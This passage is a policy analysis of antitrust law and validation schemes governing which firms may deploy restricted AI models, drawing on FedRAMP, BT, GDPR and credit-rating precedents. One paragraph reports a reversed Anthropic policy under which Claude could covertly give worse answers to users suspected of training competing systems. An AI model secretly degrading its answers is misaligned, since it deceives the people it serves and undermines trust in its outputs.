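American law generally lets a company, even a monopolist, choose its customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It stopped offering the joint ticket and then refused to sell its rival lift passes, even at full retail price. The rival's market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales and customers' goodwill without a convincing business reason.

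The Court limited this exception in *Trinko* (2004). A customer of AT&T accused Verizon of handling rivals' orders for network access badly to keep its own customers. The Court rejected the claim because Verizon provided this access only under a telecoms statute, which a regulator already enforced. It placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. In *linkLine* (2009), the Court added that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals isn't liable for a margin squeeze unless its retail prices are unlawfully low.

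Lower courts have applied these decisions to software. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), an appeals court held that, to be unlawful, a refusal must sacrifice short-term profit in a way that makes sense only because it harms competition. A developer that gives up 40 to make 42 has sacrificed nothing, so the most immediately profitable foreclosure may be the safest in court. In 2021 a federal judge ruled that Facebook could lawfully refuse its APIs to competing apps as a general policy, but thought that withdrawing access from a particular app might be different.

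A refused deployer would therefore have to define a market and prove that the developer had monopoly power in it. It would also have to show that the developer had ended a profitable relationship at a short-term loss, and that this harmed competition as well as the deployer's business. A new applicant would almost certainly fail because it has no earlier relationship with the developer. Cursor had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years, but Anthropic's offer of more computing would have made it very hard to argue that OpenAI was a monopolist.

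In a January 2025 report, FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. They warned that such deals could affect other firms' access to computing and talent, make it harder for developers to change clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that others lack. The report didn't find that anyone had broken the law, and it creates no duty to supply. But the staff's warnings are a good reason to audit hosts too, since a cloud company that sells security software may compete with the deployers whose requests it processes.

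### European law

European law is somewhat more favourable to a refused deployer. The strict test comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a dominant rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that refusing access was unlawful only if the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the applicant, had no objective justification, and concerned something indispensable. The publisher lost because it could distribute its paper by post and through shops, and hadn't shown that a second network would be uneconomic for a publisher as large as its rival.

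The Android Auto judgment of February 2025 set an easier test for challenging refusals of access to some platforms. Google had refused to make the energy company Enel's electric-car charging app compatible with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million. The Court ruled that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, an app maker does not have to prove that access is indispensable. It must show only that access would make the app more attractive to consumers and that the refusal could harm competition, even if the app and its competitors are still growing.

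An API is more like Android Auto than a private delivery network, because developers build APIs for outsiders to use. But a developer could reply that it had opened its restricted model only to a few vetted companies, and it isn't settled which test would apply in that case. The deployer would also have to prove that the developer is dominant. That would be difficult in a market for AI models in general, and easier if a regulator defined the market as models that can write working exploits. If the deployer proved dominance, it could also challenge a margin squeeze, which EU law treats as a separate abuse.

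The Digital Markets Act avoids the argument about dominance by imposing duties on very large platforms that the European Commission has named as "gatekeepers". As adopted in 2022, it covers ten types of service, including search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models as such. A model developer could still fall under it through an assistant, for example, or a host through its cloud service. The Act's ban on gatekeepers using business customers' non-public data to compete with them would be particularly useful to deployers. However, its general requirement to offer fair terms of access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks.

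In *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, Constantin (2026) points out that the EU's rules on switching between clouds protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider drops them.

### Judging a security justification

A developer would probably defend a refusal by saying the deployer was unsafe. In an American case, the developer would have to give this reason only after the deployer had shown harm to competition, and the deployer could then argue that the reason was a pretext. In Europe, a dominant company has to prove its justification and show that the refusal was proportionate. Under the Android Auto judgment, it can refuse access if providing it would endanger its platform's security or be technically impossible. Otherwise, it must develop a way to provide access within a reasonable time, and can charge an appropriate amount.

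The date of the evidence would matter a great deal, because a risk assessment that security staff wrote before the refusal is more convincing than one that lawyers wrote after the complaint. A court could also check whether the developer had applied the same standard to its own product and to deployers that don't compete with it. If the developer removed a rival for keeping logs for only 30 days while its own product kept them for 20, its security justification would look weak.

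Judges may defer to the developer on whether something milder would have worked, such as suspending one customer or withholding one ability, because a wrong guess could let an attacker in. An independent examiner who had already seen the deployer's systems would be a better-informed witness than either company. The developer's defence would be stronger if the US government had refused to clear the deployer, but if the lists are confidential, the deployer might not learn of the refusal until it sued.

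### Remedies short of a duty to supply

Because these lawsuits are slow and hard to win, a scheme's own rules matter more to most deployers. The easiest rule to adopt is that the developer must publish its terms and apply them equally. This would prevent a developer from inventing a requirement for one rival, but it offers little protection if the terms let the developer remove deployers at its discretion, as Anthropic's do.

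Notice periods give a deployer time to find another supplier. Windsurf got less than five days' notice and Cursor got 76. The right length depends on how long a deployer needs to move its customers to another model. Long notice suits commercial decisions, such as ending a contract because of a merger, but the developer should suspend access at once if an attack is in progress. A change of ownership should trigger a new check of the owner, and the deployer should keep its access until the takeover is complete.

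Equal release dates would stop the developer's own product from using a new restricted model before approved deployers can. The developer could still test the model privately. The rule should require the developer to offer the model to all approved deployers on the same day its own product gets it, without making them all wait for the slowest deployer.

Separation within the company is harder for outsiders to check. The employees who decide on access would work apart from the product teams, and their bonuses wouldn't depend on product sales. Product staff couldn't open deployers' prompts. This would make casual favouritism less likely and leave a record if someone broke the rules. But the chief executive would still run both groups and know which deployers were taking the company's customers.

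### A duty to supply, and what happened at BT

The strongest remedy is to require the developer to supply every approved deployer. Britain tried something similar with BT, its former telephone monopoly, which owned the lines into most homes and also sold broadband over them. Rivals had a right to rent the lines but complained that BT served its own retail business better. In 2005 BT agreed with the regulator, Ofcom, to move the lines into a separate division, Openreach. For the main wholesale products, Openreach had to offer rivals the same product, terms, timescales and systems as BT's own retail business.

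The number of lines that rivals rented and ran with their own equipment rose from about 200,000 at the end of 2005 to more than five million three years later. Rental charges had also fallen around that time, so the rise can't all be attributed to separation. *Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2015) found that these rivals increased broadband take-up only in the early years but continued to improve its quality. Competition from cable, which had its own network, improved both. This fits the Cournot result that deployers can't replace a second developer.

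Disputes continued after the separation. In 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had wrongly reduced the compensation it owed other companies for late installations. That year BT also agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company. Equal treatment needed more than a decade of enforcement even with a dedicated regulator, which an AI scheme would not have at the start.

The main objection to such duties is that companies invest less if they must share the results. The Supreme Court made this argument in *Trinko*, and there is some evidence for it. *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012) studied more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 European countries and found that access regulation reduced investment both across the industry and by individual companies. The problem could be worse in AI, because a telephone line lasts for decades while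 a developer may have only months before an open model catches up.

How much investment falls depends on the wholesale price. A regulator can cap that price at the developer's retail price minus the costs it saves by not serving the customer. In the scanning example, if those costs are $300, the maximum wholesale price would be $1,000 instead of $1,200. The developer would earn as much from a deployer's sale as from its own, so it would keep most of its reward for building the model. Customers would have more sellers to choose from, but this rule wouldn't lower the developer's markup.

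The other objection is that a duty to supply would make it harder to stop misuse. The comparison with BT is weakest here, because renting a line to a careless broadband company doesn't help anyone write an exploit. A developer that expects a lawsuit over every removal may also hesitate to remove a deployer when it should. The duty should therefore cover only deployers that continue to pass the checks, and the developer should be able to suspend one on reasonable suspicion. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence within, say, ten days and restore access if the evidence was inadequate. The developer would pay compensation only if it had acted in bad faith.

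## Testing whether validation protects incumbents

A duty to supply approved deployers doesn't help a firm that can't get approved. If the checks cost newcomers more than they cost incumbents (firms already established in the market), or keep newcomers out altogether, the incumbents gain what people often call a "regulatory moat", even if nobody intended it.

### Five ways to build a moat

Validation can favour incumbents through its cost, early access, the criteria, the discretion of the people who apply them, or the status approval gives. Each leaves different evidence, and a scheme can favour incumbents in one of these ways but not the others.

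Cost is the easiest to calculate. Suppose getting and keeping approval costs $2 million a year in audits, security staff and record-keeping. That is 20% of revenue for a firm with sales of $10 million and 0.02% for a firm with sales of $10 billion. If the smaller firm normally has a 15% profit margin, the checks turn a $1.5 million profit into a $500,000 loss. The larger firm may pay more because it has more offices and employees to check, but even $20 million would be only 0.2% of its revenue.

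The 2026 programmes are probably much cheaper than this for most applicants, because they rely heavily on documents and on what applicants say about themselves. Independent audits and test attacks would cost more, so a developer that improves its checks may raise the barrier to entry unless somebody helps small firms pay.

Early access gives a lasting lead when customers sign long contracts. Suppose 1,000 hospitals buy security testing on three-year contracts that expire evenly over time, so about 28 hospitals choose a supplier each month. A deployer with two months of exclusive access to a new model could win up to 56 of them. With six months, the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and its opening of general applications, it could win up to 167. It would keep those hospitals until their contracts ended, even if every rival got the model as soon as the exclusive period was over.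 These are upper limits, since some hospitals would choose on price or stay with a supplier they like.

The early deployer may also learn faster. Azoulay and colleagues describe "data network effects", in which people's use of a model produces information that helps the company improve it. A deployer could similarly learn which hospital systems cause the model to make errors and adjust its product before competitors start.

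Criteria can favour incumbents even when everyone who writes them is honest. For example, a security company that has held a certificate for ten years may sincerely consider it a minimum requirement. Azoulay and colleagues count benchmarks and metrics among the assets that established AI companies control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly edited a draft of the US framework for reviewing new models, but the public does not know which edits the administration accepted. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that these companies had not seen the details of the final version on the day officials presented it.

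Vague criteria give examiners more discretion, which favors applicants with connections. An applicant who knows somebody at the developer can find out what the examiners want and fix a weak application before it fails, while an outsider has to guess. In August, US senators asked the administration for the public standards it uses to restrict models, including restrictions on which customers may have them. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the office of Senator Adam Schiff, requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

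Finally, customers may treat approval as a sign of quality. Most hospitals can't judge how good a security firm is, so they may prefer one that Anthropic or the government has approved, even for work that doesn't involve a restricted model. This advantage can arise even when the checks are cheap, fair and quick. If it does, an approved firm's sales of its ordinary products should rise soon after it announces its approval.

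### What happened to small vendors after the GDPR

The best evidence on compliance rules and concentration comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies collect and share personal data. Most websites use outside technology vendors for tasks such as placing advertisements and counting visitors. Enforcement began on 25 May 2018, increasing the legal risk for websites that shared visitors' data with careless vendors.

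*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 top websites used before and after GDPR enforcement began. A week after it began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, which raised market concentration, as measured by the HHI, by an estimated 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, which makes it more likely that the GDPR was the cause.

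The overall effect on concentration had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. A review of a validation scheme in its first month could therefore find an advantage for incumbents that later disappears, or miss one that lasts in one part of the market.

Johnson and Shriver, in *Data minimization & concentration*, suggest several reasons why large vendors might gain. Large vendors have more resources for compliance, websites may expect them to follow the rules better, and visitors may find it easier to give consent to a few companies they recognise. The first is a cost advantage, while the other two are closer to the status that approval gives. Large vendors may also have better products, which would be unrelated to the law.

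Studies using other data disagree about whether the GDPR increased concentration. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. But *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) found no increase in concentration among providers of trackers, the tools that record what people do online. It estimated that websites had about 15% fewer trackers than they would have had without the GDPR. On average, a website lost about two trackers from providers with a high market share and almost none from those with a low share.

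Concentration among tracking companies in mobile apps also changed little. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) put their HHI at 1,120 in 2017 and 1,150 in 2020, on the usual 10,000-point scale. With more weight given to popular apps, the index fell from 710 to 670. Comparing two years can't separate the GDPR's effect from everything else that changed between them, but the comparison shows no sign of a large and lasting moat.

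Small websites, which were customers of these vendors, seem to have been harmed too. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covered 6,387 websites in 24 industries. Weekly visits were down by about 5% three months after the GDPR and 10% after 18 months, and the smallest websites were among those that lost the most. But nearly a quarter of the websites gained visitors.

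A model developer choosing deployers has a similar reason to prefer well-known firms. The GDPR is a weaker comparison in other ways. It applies to every company that handles personal data and has no list of approved vendors, so it can't show what happens when an examiner has discretion or when some firms get a product early. A vendor that lost customers could also keep selling, whereas a firm that fails validation can't offer the restricted model.

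### Credit-rating agencies since 1975

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, are a closer match for discretion and status. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". Other regulators later used this label in rules for banks, insurers and investment funds. A rating from an agency without the label was therefore worth much less to many investors.

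The SEC didn't define the label in its rules. It accepted Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch from the start, and its staff dealt with later applicants by letter, with no deadline. In practice an agency had to show that the market already relied on its ratings, which was difficult when many investors wanted ratings only from recognised agencies. The SEC recognised four more agencies over the next 25 years, but mergers made all four part of Fitch, so by the end of 2000 there were again only three recognised agencies.

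Congress replaced this system with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, which was meant to help newcomers. The Act set out what an applicant had to submit and gave the SEC 90 days to approve an application or begin proceedings to refuse it. A new agency still needed three years' experience and statements from at least ten large investors who had used its ratings. Incumbents that the SEC had already recognised didn't need the statements.

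The number of recognised agencies doubled from five to ten by mid-2008, but in the early 2020s the three largest still accounted for roughly 95% of outstanding ratings, only a few percentage points less than at the time of the reform. Standard & Poor's had about half and Moody's about a third, which gives an HHI of around 3,700, twice the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Smaller agencies have done better in rating securities backed by bundles of loans.

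These figures fit the idea that opaque recognition created a lead that lasted after the rules improved, but they don't prove it. The three agencies already led the market before 1975, and investors like to compare bonds on scales they know. The whole country changed its rules at once, so there is no similar American market without recognition to compare against.

AI access programmes share some of the old credit-rating system's faults. The US government has published no criteria for trusted partners, and a firm may need customers to gain approval while needing approval to win customers. But regulators gave investors a financial reason to use recognised rating agencies, and no comparable rule is known to push hospitals towards trusted deployers. Investors also had decades to get used to relying on those agencies. If an open-weight model catches up within months, an excluded security firm may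 get another chance much sooner than a small rating agency did.

### Complaints about the unpublished US framework

Smaller developers complained about the US framework as soon as officials presented it to a few large companies in August. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies that weren't briefed might not volunteer for a review because they knew too little about it.

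The companies also worried about status. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that some expected customers to move to closed models that looked "government-approved". Companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did. Others saw an advantage in being left out, because they would face fewer obstacles while trying to catch up with the leaders. Nolan didn't quote any small developer by name.

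The review could also hurt small developers more than large ones. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, and a review can take 30 days. A start-up with enough cash for a year would spend about 8% of it waiting to release a finished product. The delay would have little effect on a company that was still earning money from other products.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to President Trump on 9 September, 28 organisations warned that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, and Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually takes the opposite side in such arguments. They accepted that the government might need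 to withhold some parts of the framework, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure.

The signatories appear to be policy and advocacy groups, not AI developers, so they are less likely to be seeking a commercial advantage, but they also weren't describing their own experience. They explained in their letter how secrecy could harm small laboratories but didn't identify one that had lost a customer. The headline of Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, claims more than the evidence supports. The reporting supports the claim that large companies saw the framework first, but it doesn't measure how much they gained.

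Proving that a scheme unfairly excluded a firm would require evidence that the firm tried to join and met the standard, that the scheme refused it or kept it waiting, and that a similar incumbent got in. Proving harm to competition would also require evidence that customers had fewer good choices or paid more. Nobody appears to have published such a case about the framework or the developers' programmes. That is only weak evidence that the schemes are fair, and suspicion is still reasonable, because the government has withheld the names of the partners it cleared and a rejected company may not know who rejected it.

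### The reported "national champions"

On 15 November, Yoko Kubota and Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that the Trump administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. This seemed to confirm that the government was choosing winners. Reuters, in a summary carried by CNA as *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*, said it couldn't immediately verify the report. Stan (2026) writes in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* that the aim was to help American companies win foreign customers from Chinese rivals by selling chips, models and other products in packages.

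The next day the Commerce Department selected 33 groups of companies for its American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), which has the same aim. The Journal may have been describing this announcement. But three days later, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) still treated the champions as a separate list. The government adds to the confusion with a Federal Register notice that reserves "National Champion Enterprises" for certain foreign companies that supply the models or the largest part of the hardware in an export package.

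The export programme is more transparent than the framework. In *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026), the International Trade Administration said officials would judge applications by published criteria. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* lists these as national security, cybersecurity, and whether a proposal meets the programme's requirements and advances its policy goals. The International Trade Administration also reported receiving 78 applications, so outsiders can calculate that Commerce had selected about 42% of them by mid-November, but they can't compare the selection rates of large and small firms.

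Its rules did favour companies with wide reach, because each group had to offer everything from hardware and data to models, security and applications. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that only 19 companies lead the 33 groups, with several leading more than one. A small firm could join a group, but it would usually need a larger company to organise the rest. On 30 November, Commerce opened a second route for groups pursuing a single deal, which need to supply only the parts that deal requires. This should make it easier for specialist firms to take part.

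Neither list determines who may use a restricted model, so neither is evidence that validation excludes anyone. But selection for export does bring advantages, including help from American diplomats, faster export-control reviews and referrals for government financing. Palo Alto Networks, a launch partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, leads one of the export groups, and foreign customers could take both roles as signs of quality. The company might have both roles because of its connections, or because it is large and good at security. To tell which, a reviewer would have to compare it with similar firms that applied to both schemes and failed.

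### Shut out by the checks or by a lack of computing

Some complaints about access are really about money and chips. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, warns of a "permissioned frontier", in which a few private companies decide who may work with the best models. He also notes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars and that enough computing power for it is increasingly scarce. A university with every permission it wanted could therefore still be unable to train one.

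One way to tell the two barriers apart is to ask what an excluded organisation could do if it were approved tomorrow. A security firm that reaches the model through an API could start selling within weeks, so validation was keeping it out. A would-be developer without chips would still be unable to train a model. A yearly compliance cost of $2 million is only 0.2% of a $1 billion training run, but it could put a deployer with sales of $10 million out of business. Validation is therefore more likely to protect incumbent deployers than incumbent developers. This conclusion would not hold for a rule that barred new developers outright or delayed them for months.

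If Anthropic or OpenAI has too few chips to serve everyone, it may admit fewer deployers or limit how much each can use. A real shortage should also cause queues and tighter limits for approved deployers at busy times, and it should ease when the developer adds capacity. If the developer's own product keeps growing while deployers wait, the shortage alone doesn't explain why the deployers were the ones who had to wait. Developers should also give the right reason for a refusal, because a firm that is told "security" when the problem was capacity may spend money fixing the wrong thing.

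Konwinski's example of a developer abusing its position was an Anthropic policy under which Claude could give worse answers, without telling the user, to people who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. The policy could have affected customers who had passed every check, so an investigation confined to admission decisions would have missed it.

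### When a rule that helps incumbents is still worth having

Validation may be justified even if it favours incumbents. Large firms may be safer, and a rule that keeps out some good small firms may prevent a disaster. Suppose a requirement costs customers $15 million a year in higher prices because several small deployers leave. If it cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion breach from 3% to 1%, it saves $20 million a year on average. Customers and the public are together $5 million a year better off, even though incumbents also gain.

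Competition can weaken standards, too. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch took a larger share of the credit-rating market from the mid-1990s, the other two agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Borrowers pay for their own ratings, so the agencies had a reason to please them. Deployers have a similar reason to be lenient with paying customers. Admitting more deployers without testing how well they screen customers could lower prices but also let in more attackers.

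Without a restrictive list, there may also be no outside access at all, as happened with Mythos 5 for part of June. Three approved deployers give customers more choice than none, even if all three are incumbents, and this is a good defence of a hurried list during an emergency.

Comparing a scheme with no access is much less convincing once the scheme has had time to improve, because that comparison would justify almost any list of deployers, even one based on favouritism. A better comparison is with the next best set of checks. In the example above, suppose a shared audit would cut the chance of a breach from 3% to 1.2% and cost customers only $3 million. It would reduce expected losses by $18 million, for a net gain of $15 million. The original requirement's net gain was only $5 million, so it was a poor choice even though it was better than no requirement.

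### A test for reviewers

A reviewer with access to a scheme's records could look for a moat with the measures below.

| What to examine | Result that would suggest a moat | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate by firm size, among firms that passed the same security test | Small firms still fare worse | Criteria or discretion |
| Waiting time by firm size, from a complete application to first use | Small firms wait longer | Discretion, leading to early access for others |
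| New entrants each year, and their sales two years later | Few enter, or they stay tiny | Cost or early access |
| Who wrote each criterion, and who already met it | Incumbents proposed rules that cost them nothing | Criteria |
| Rejected applicants' later record | They cause no more incidents than similar admitted firms | Criteria or discretion |
| The risk that each requirement reduces | Nobody can name one | Cost or criteria |
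| Approved firms' sales of products that don't use the model | Sales jump after approval | Status |

Acceptance rates can mislead if the reviewer ignores differences in security. Suppose a scheme admits 36 of 40 large applicants (90%) and 90 of 200 small ones (45%). If 37 of the large firms and 100 of the small ones passed an independent test attack, and the scheme admitted none that failed, the acceptance rates among firms that passed are 97% and 90%. The gap shrinks from 45 percentage points to seven. The reviewer should then check whether the test was fair, for example whether it required equipment that only large firms own.

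The sample also needs to be large enough. If a scheme admits eight of ten large applicants and six of twelve small ones, the difference could easily be due to chance. The records leave out firms that never applied, so the reviewer should interview some of them, along with firms that abandoned an application, because a high cost may discourage small firms before anyone rejects them.

The median waiting time (the wait of the middle applicant) is more useful than the average, which a few very slow cases can distort. Waiting time should be measured from when the application is complete. But if small firms take longer to complete their applications because nobody will answer their questions, that delay should be reported too.

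The credit-rating reform showed that counting new entrants isn't enough. The reviewer should also find out whether they win customers and, if so, whether they take them from incumbents or only serve buyers no one else wanted.

Rejected applicants' later behaviour is the hardest evidence to interpret. Egan-Jones, a small rating agency, applied for SEC recognition in 1998 and got it in December 2007. In the meantime it gained a reputation for spotting trouble at Enron and WorldCom before the big agencies did, which suggests that the SEC was keeping out a useful competitor. But in 2013 the SEC barred it for 18 months from rating government and asset-backed securities as a recognised agency, because its 2008 application contained false statements about its experience. Since one firm's record can support either conclusion, the reviewer needs to follow many applicants.

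Rejected AI deployers also have fewer chances to cause harm because they don't have the restricted model, so their clean record may show only that the checks worked. It is more informative to follow firms that a scheme rejected at first and admitted later, and compare them with similar firms admitted the first time. Scheme operators could learn faster by admitting some borderline applicants at random to the lowest tier, where mistakes do less damage.

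Each requirement needs to be examined separately. Anthropic requires some testing firms to have been registered for at least a year, which makes it harder to set up a company just to get access. An attacker can still buy an old company, so the reviewer should check how many suspicious applicants the rule has stopped and how many honest ones it has delayed. A minimum revenue of $100 million would be much harder to defend. It might show that a firm can pay damages, but insurance could show that too, and revenue doesn't show whether the firm protects its credentials.

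## Designing validation that newcomers can pass

Almost every rule that helps an honest newcomer get through validation also helps an attacker a little, so a designer has to know how much each one weakens security. The US government has faced this problem since 2011 with FedRAMP, its scheme for checking the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. FedRAMP is a useful precedent because its old rules kept many small companies out, and its managers have recently changed those rules.

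### FedRAMP and its sponsors

Under FedRAMP's original rules, a company normally needed a sponsor, a federal agency that wanted its service and would take it through the process. The company paid an independent assessor to test the service. The agency then decided whether to accept the risk, FedRAMP staff reviewed the file, and other agencies could reuse the work.

This gave agencies a reason to wait for another agency to sponsor a service first. An industry group complained in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used, and FedRAMP (2025) quoted the complaint in its account of what had gone wrong. A new company couldn't get approved without a sponsor, but it struggled to win a government customer who might sponsor it until it had been approved. American "trusted partners" appear to need a similar introduction from a developer.

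The process was also slow and expensive. The Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that agencies and companies estimated the cost at anywhere from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Fitzgerald (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x*, puts the wait for an agency's approval at 12 to 18 months or more, even for large companies, though her employer sells compliance software and benefits if the old route looks bad. By late 2024 nearly 90 services were waiting for review by FedRAMP, which planned to finish only 50 that year.

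### What the 20x reform changed

In March 2025, FedRAMP announced a new route called 20x, under which companies no longer need a sponsor. They show that they meet "Key Security Indicators", such as secure logins for all staff, instead of describing every security measure in a long document. They also use software to keep checking the indicators.

FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the first pilot drew 26 complete applications, but staff reviewed only 13 before it ended in September 2025. The largest group of applicants sold tools for managing compliance, so the pilot first helped companies that already understood the rules. A second pilot, for services that needed stronger security, opened that November and attracted 14 qualifying applications. According to FedRAMP (2026), the first approvals came less than four months later, but assessors weren't sure how thoroughly to test.

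The full scheme opened in August 2026 with classes that require progressively more evidence. A company can enter at Class A with a recent SOC 2 Type II report, an outside auditor's assessment of whether its security measures worked over a period of months (FedRAMP, 2026). Once a federal customer uses the service, the company has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. Fitzgerald counts 11 Class A certifications by 10 November. The AI search company Perplexity received the first full certification at Class C, the middle level, on 29 October, two months after applications opened.

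By mid-2024, FedRAMP had approved fewer than 350 services. By 22 November 2026 it listed 557, but only 37 had come through its new route, 20x. Most of the growth therefore came from the old route, where FedRAMP cleared its backlog. GSA, the agency that runs FedRAMP, reported 114 approvals in the fiscal year to July 2025, more than double the previous year's total (GSA, 2025). 20x had produced only four approvals by then.

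GSA estimated that approval times had fallen from over a year to about five weeks, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). Fitzgerald describes the five weeks as review time, so the estimate probably excludes the months a company spent finding a sponsor and preparing its file. FedRAMP achieved this while losing more than 50 staff in a year, which left it with 28, MeriTalk reported. Better management or shallower reviews could explain the speed. To find out, FedRAMP would have to compare security incidents at services it approved before and after the change. It would also need to count approvals by company size to show whether small firms gained.

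### Rules an outsider can follow

An AI scheme should publish everything an applicant must achieve and keep a confidential annex on how examiners catch cheats. The annex might describe which customer files examiners sample, what stories their invented customers tell, and which usage patterns trigger an alert. The annex must not add requirements, or an honest firm could fail a test it could not prepare for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends something close to this for American trusted partners, with the standards agency NIST publishing criteria based on what an organisation does.

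An attacker can learn from published criteria which documents to forge. The scheme can limit this risk by relying on evidence that is hard to fake, such as the results of test attacks.

Requirements should also depend on what the applicant wants to do. Hurel and colleagues built a matrix for outside evaluators that rates how severe each of the main security risks is under six kinds of access, from sending queries to inspecting a model's internals. A similar matrix for deployers would show why a firm that only scans its customers' code shouldn't face the same checks as one that holds model weights.

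But an attacker can enter at the lowest tier, behave well for a year and then ask for more, so each step up needs a new check. The lowest tier should include only abilities whose misuse would be tolerable. It still won't be harmless, since four of Anthropic's 50 test attacks succeeded despite the safeguards on the company's lowest tier.

Decision deadlines protect small firms, which can't wait a year. But a hurried examiner may approve a weak applicant or refuse a good one just to close the case. FedRAMP's first pilot shows that a deadline does little without enough reviewers, since half the applications were unfinished when the pilot ended. A missed deadline shouldn't lead to automatic approval for anything dangerous. The scheme could instead refund the fee, pass the case to a senior examiner and publish the number of late decisions.

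A refused firm should be told in writing which published requirement it failed and what evidence was missing. For example, an honest firm that reads "you did not confirm that customers own the networks you test" can see what to fix without learning which of the invented customers used in the test it accepted. An attacker would also learn something from these reasons, so the scheme should limit how often a firm can reapply and should use different tests each time.

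Appeals should go to someone who didn't make the original decision, doesn't work for the developer, and can also see the confidential evidence. Appeals also let in some malicious applicants, as in the earlier example. For exploit development, the reviewer could order a new check by a different examiner instead of admitting the firm directly. That would let in fewer attackers but make honest firms wait longer.

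Easier admission is also less risky when the scheme removes members that stop meeting its rules. FedRAMP has a very easy way to find some of them. In July 2026 it messaged the security contact of every service to see whether anyone would answer. FedRAMP reported that 652 services responded, and that ten certified services did not and would lose their certification unless they fixed the problem. A developer could test deployers the same way before it needs to reach them about an attack.

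### Making the checks affordable

Secure premises and round-the-clock monitoring can cost a small firm more than the examination itself. Several firms could share a facility where approved employees use the model on locked-down computers and the operator keeps the logs and credentials. Ten firms could then split the cost of one security team. But a break-in might expose all ten, and the operator could see sensitive work by competing companies. The facility should therefore keep each firm's data and credentials separate, and its operator shouldn't sell security services itself.

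The scheme can help with the remaining costs by charging fees in proportion to revenue or by paying part of a small firm's audit bill. A small levy on sales of restricted access would raise the money from companies that already benefit. Applicants should still pay something, because cheap applications will attract more weak candidates, who take up examiners' time. The help shouldn't depend on passing, because a firm that fears losing its subsidy has another reason to hide a problem.

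Recognising another organisation's checks also saves money. FedRAMP assembles the evidence, and each agency decides whether it is good enough for its own purpose. Fitzgerald quotes a FedRAMP official saying that certification is not a "blanket approval" for any federal use. AI developers could share evidence in the same way, so a deployer that wants to compare Claude with GPT would go through one audit instead of two.

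A shared check also spreads its mistakes to everyone who relies on it, and an old report may describe a company that has since changed. The scheme should accept recent reports on ordinary matters, such as office security, but do its own tests of how deployers check their customers. Accepting existing reports may save less than expected. Nobody in FedRAMP's first pilot was interested in reusing an existing assessment such as SOC 2, perhaps because it didn't provide the information the pilot required.

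Finally, a requirement should end when it no longer keeps a dangerous ability from attackers. An independent laboratory could test the best open-weight models for the restricted abilities every three months. If an open model solves, say, 90% as many realistic exploit tasks as the restricted model at a similar cost, the entry requirement for exploit development would lapse within 30 days unless the operator published a reason to keep it. An open model might do well on the test but badly on real networks, and lifting the requirement would then give attackers an ability they didn't have. Testing each ability separately reduces that risk, and the scheme can still ban attacking systems without permission after the requirement lapses.

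### Who would do the checking

An independent body would avoid the developer's conflict of interest and the government's political conflicts. Two California laws and the White House accord are creating work for such bodies, but none of the three has produced a validator for deployers.

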